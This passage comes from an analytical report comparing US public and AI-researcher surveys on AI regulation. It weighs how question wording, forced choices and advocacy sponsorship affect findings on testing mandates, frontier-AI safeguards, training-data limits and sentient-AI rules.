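| Seek a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs | – | 77% |

Support for the test was almost the same in 2025, when people read arguments, as in 2026, when they did not. Support for the deepfake rules and the weapons treaty was 2 to 6 points lower with arguments. The audit proposal had no arguments of its own in 2025, although people had just read the debate about testing. The surveys were six months apart and the 2026 descriptions were shorter, so the arguments may not explain these small differences. The results still suggest that hearing the case against AI rules does not greatly reduce support for them.

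Almost everyone picked a side in both surveys, whereas 21% of the public told Pew they were not sure. Pushing undecided people to choose can raise both support and opposition, so the two surveys' percentages aren't directly comparable with Pew's 58%.

The 2025 survey provides evidence on whether people want legal duties and whether they still want them after hearing objections, which Pew's question left open. It provides much less evidence on frontier AI. The testing and auditing rules cover software that makes decisions about people's lives, which may be far simpler than a frontier model. The training-data rule deals more directly with how companies build AI, but the Program for Public Consultation presented it mainly as a way to make tests and audits work better. The 2026 question about "large-scale AI programs" comes closer to frontier AI, but it did not specify what the treaty would require.

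Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked 2,122 US adults about a different kind of legal duty. More than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). Support crossed party lines and included the people most positive about AI. Such a right would bind hospitals, courts and agencies that use AI, but it wouldn't require frontier developers to change how they build their models.

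### Questions about advanced AI

Organizations that campaign on frontier AI ask some of the most direct questions about it. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that advocates government action on AI risks, polled 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). Most of its policy questions made people choose between options, each presented with its strongest objection. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required safeguards on advanced AI to either no regulation or a ban, with negligible differences between the parties. Support for oversight persisted when the pollsters framed the question in other ways.

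This poll measures support for a legal requirement on advanced AI in the face of an objection. But "required safeguards" could mean anything from a duty to publish a safety plan to a license that the government can revoke. People who agree that some safeguards should be compulsory may still disagree about the difficult details.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asked about AI at or above the level of human experts. Nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. A pause is a more specific policy than heavy regulation, though people may differ widely on what would count as proof.

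These results are compatible with the preference for safeguards over a ban if people see a pause as temporary. Someone might support a pause when asked about it alone and still prefer safeguards when offered both.

Both organizations want stronger AI policy, which doesn't make their numbers wrong but is a reason to look closely at their wording. A more neutral question would name one duty and the companies it applies to. Verasight asked a question like this in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a poll of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026. It asked whether people supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing for their most powerful AI systems". Respondents were judging a specific legal duty on frontier developers, although the question left out the penalty and the cost.

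### Polls about "more regulation" and general priorities

Pollsters more often ask about regulation in general, and some of their questions supply the starting point that Pew's question lacked.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys that asked its randomly recruited panel whether the government had done enough about AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65% in February and March 2026 to 68% in June and July, when 1,320 adults answered, but the rise is small enough to be chance. Most Republicans thought a government led by their own party had done too little (53% in the first survey and 58% in the second).

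That is good evidence that most US adults want more regulation than they believe exists. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in the first survey whether the federal government or the states should take the lead in regulating AI, 33% weren't sure, while 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose the states.

Other polls have also found that most respondents want more AI regulation. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, and 48% wanted AI to be "much more regulated" while another 27% wanted "somewhat more regulated". Navigator Research reports that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. Even among people who said they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation.

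Support for a new federal AI agency also depends on how the question is asked. In Navigator's poll, respondents could choose up to three bodies that they most trusted to regulate AI. Only 33% chose a new federal agency, compared with 48% who chose independent experts. Yet 80% favored creating such an agency when the Program for Public Consultation asked about it alone. Many people probably think a new agency would be better than nothing but don't trust it more than the alternatives, which a poll can't reveal if it offers only one proposal at a time.

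People can want more regulation without considering it urgent. When Navigator Research asked people to name the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21% named AI. That share had tripled in ten months but was still far below the 61% who named inflation and the cost of living. Congress could therefore fail to pass a popular AI law without many voters holding it against its members.

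The Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults about policy goals from September 24 to 28, 2026, using NORC's randomly recruited panel. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said the government should prioritize protecting US workers and keeping AI under human control. Almost nobody would argue for the opposite of either goal. Someone who thinks companies can keep AI under control by themselves could give the same answer as someone who wants the government to license every frontier model.

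For *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes AI oversight by independent experts, conducted 2,036 interviews in August and September 2025. It asked about 17 "guardrails", which it described by purpose, such as keeping children safe or protecting privacy. All 17 had majority support, from 64% for a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI to 78% for children's safety. People may have approved of each purpose without thinking much about the policy. "Guardrail" could also mean a law, an industry standard or a setting in an app.

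### What AI researchers have said about rules

Far fewer surveys have asked AI researchers what the law should require. The largest to touch on the subject comes from University College London (UCL). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 4,260 authors of AI papers, surveyed in June and July 2024, just before Pew began its surveys. Only 7.6% of those invited responded. About three-quarters worked at universities or research organizations, and a quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States.

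The researchers judged several statements about responsibility and regulation:

- **Regulators:** Almost all agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. That tells a regulator what to think about without saying what it should require.
- **Accountability:** Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world effects. This could mean legal liability, but it could also mean a moral duty.
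- **Training data:** Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted limits, with companies either getting explicit permission or letting people opt out.

Of the three results, the one on training data comes closest to showing support for a binding rule on frontier AI, because frontier developers train their models on vast amounts of text and images. Similar shares of researchers in industry (43%) and universities (47%) wanted companies to need explicit permission. But the question was about the rights of the people who made the data, so a researcher who wants photographers to have a say over their pictures may still oppose mandatory safety tests.

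Most of the researchers also wanted advanced AI models to be open source, meaning roughly that anyone could download and modify them. Some proposals for regulating frontier AI would restrict this. Researchers could therefore support one binding rule and oppose another, and their answers to a general question about regulation wouldn't show the difference.

O'Donovan and colleagues report no question about safety tests, licenses or other legal duties designed for frontier AI. When they asked researchers to name their biggest worry, 4% named regulation, a category that combined worries about too much, too little and badly designed regulation. They cite Pew as showing that experts and the public both want more regulation, which is a stronger claim than Pew's question supports.

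Other surveys of researchers provide less evidence about specific rules. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 authors mainly for forecasts, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction, but someone's estimate of that chance doesn't show which laws they would support. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which O'Donovan and colleagues also describe, 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of human-level AI. This is a view about research priorities, which researchers could act on without any new law.

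In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 524 machine-learning researchers rated how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, and gave high ratings to scientific and international organizations. They answered three years before ChatGPT was released, so their ratings are now mostly of historical interest.

#### Where researchers and the public answered the same questions

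*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. Both groups saw the same statements about AI systems that can feel and perceive, so their views on regulation can be compared directly, though on an unusual topic. Most people in both groups doubted that such systems existed yet.

| View of AI systems with subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
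|---|---|---|
| Agreed that governments should regulate them immediately | 41% | 66% |
| Disagreed that governments should ban them | 66% | 41% |
| Rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them | 78% | 70% |
| Agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |

The researchers were at least as likely as the public to reject a hands-off policy. But they split almost evenly on immediate regulation, with 40% against it, while two-thirds of the public favored it. Each person saw a random half of the 14 statements, so the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about 8 points, much smaller than the 25-point gap.

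So two groups can agree that the government should regulate something and still disagree sharply about what it should do now. There could be a similar disagreement behind Pew's 56% and 58%. The researchers' doubts about regulating hypothetical sentient machines may not extend to safety tests for existing models, but the researchers may not share the public's enthusiasm for those tests either. The full report from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation also found that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely.

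More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier," which asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. Because they chose to sign, the letter doesn't show what share of their colleagues agreed.

#### How much direct evidence each group has

| Question | US adults | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Do they want more regulation than exists now? | Yes: 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little | No direct result |
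| Do they want a particular legal duty? | Yes: 79% favored tests for decision-making AI | Partly: more than 65% wanted limits on training data |
| Do they want legal duties for frontier AI in particular? | Probably: voters preferred required safeguards in the AI Policy Institute poll | No direct result on safety rules |
| Does support survive objections? | Yes for decision-making AI, and probably for advanced AI | No direct result |

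There is strong evidence that most of the public wants more regulation and would accept legal duties for some kinds of AI. The evidence is weaker for frontier AI, where it depends more on campaigning organizations and broadly worded questions. None of these surveys measured whether researchers support a legal duty to make frontier AI safer. A pollster could ask them without much difficulty by rewriting the Maryland testing proposal to cover frontier models, keeping the arguments on both sides, and sending it to a list of experts like Pew's.
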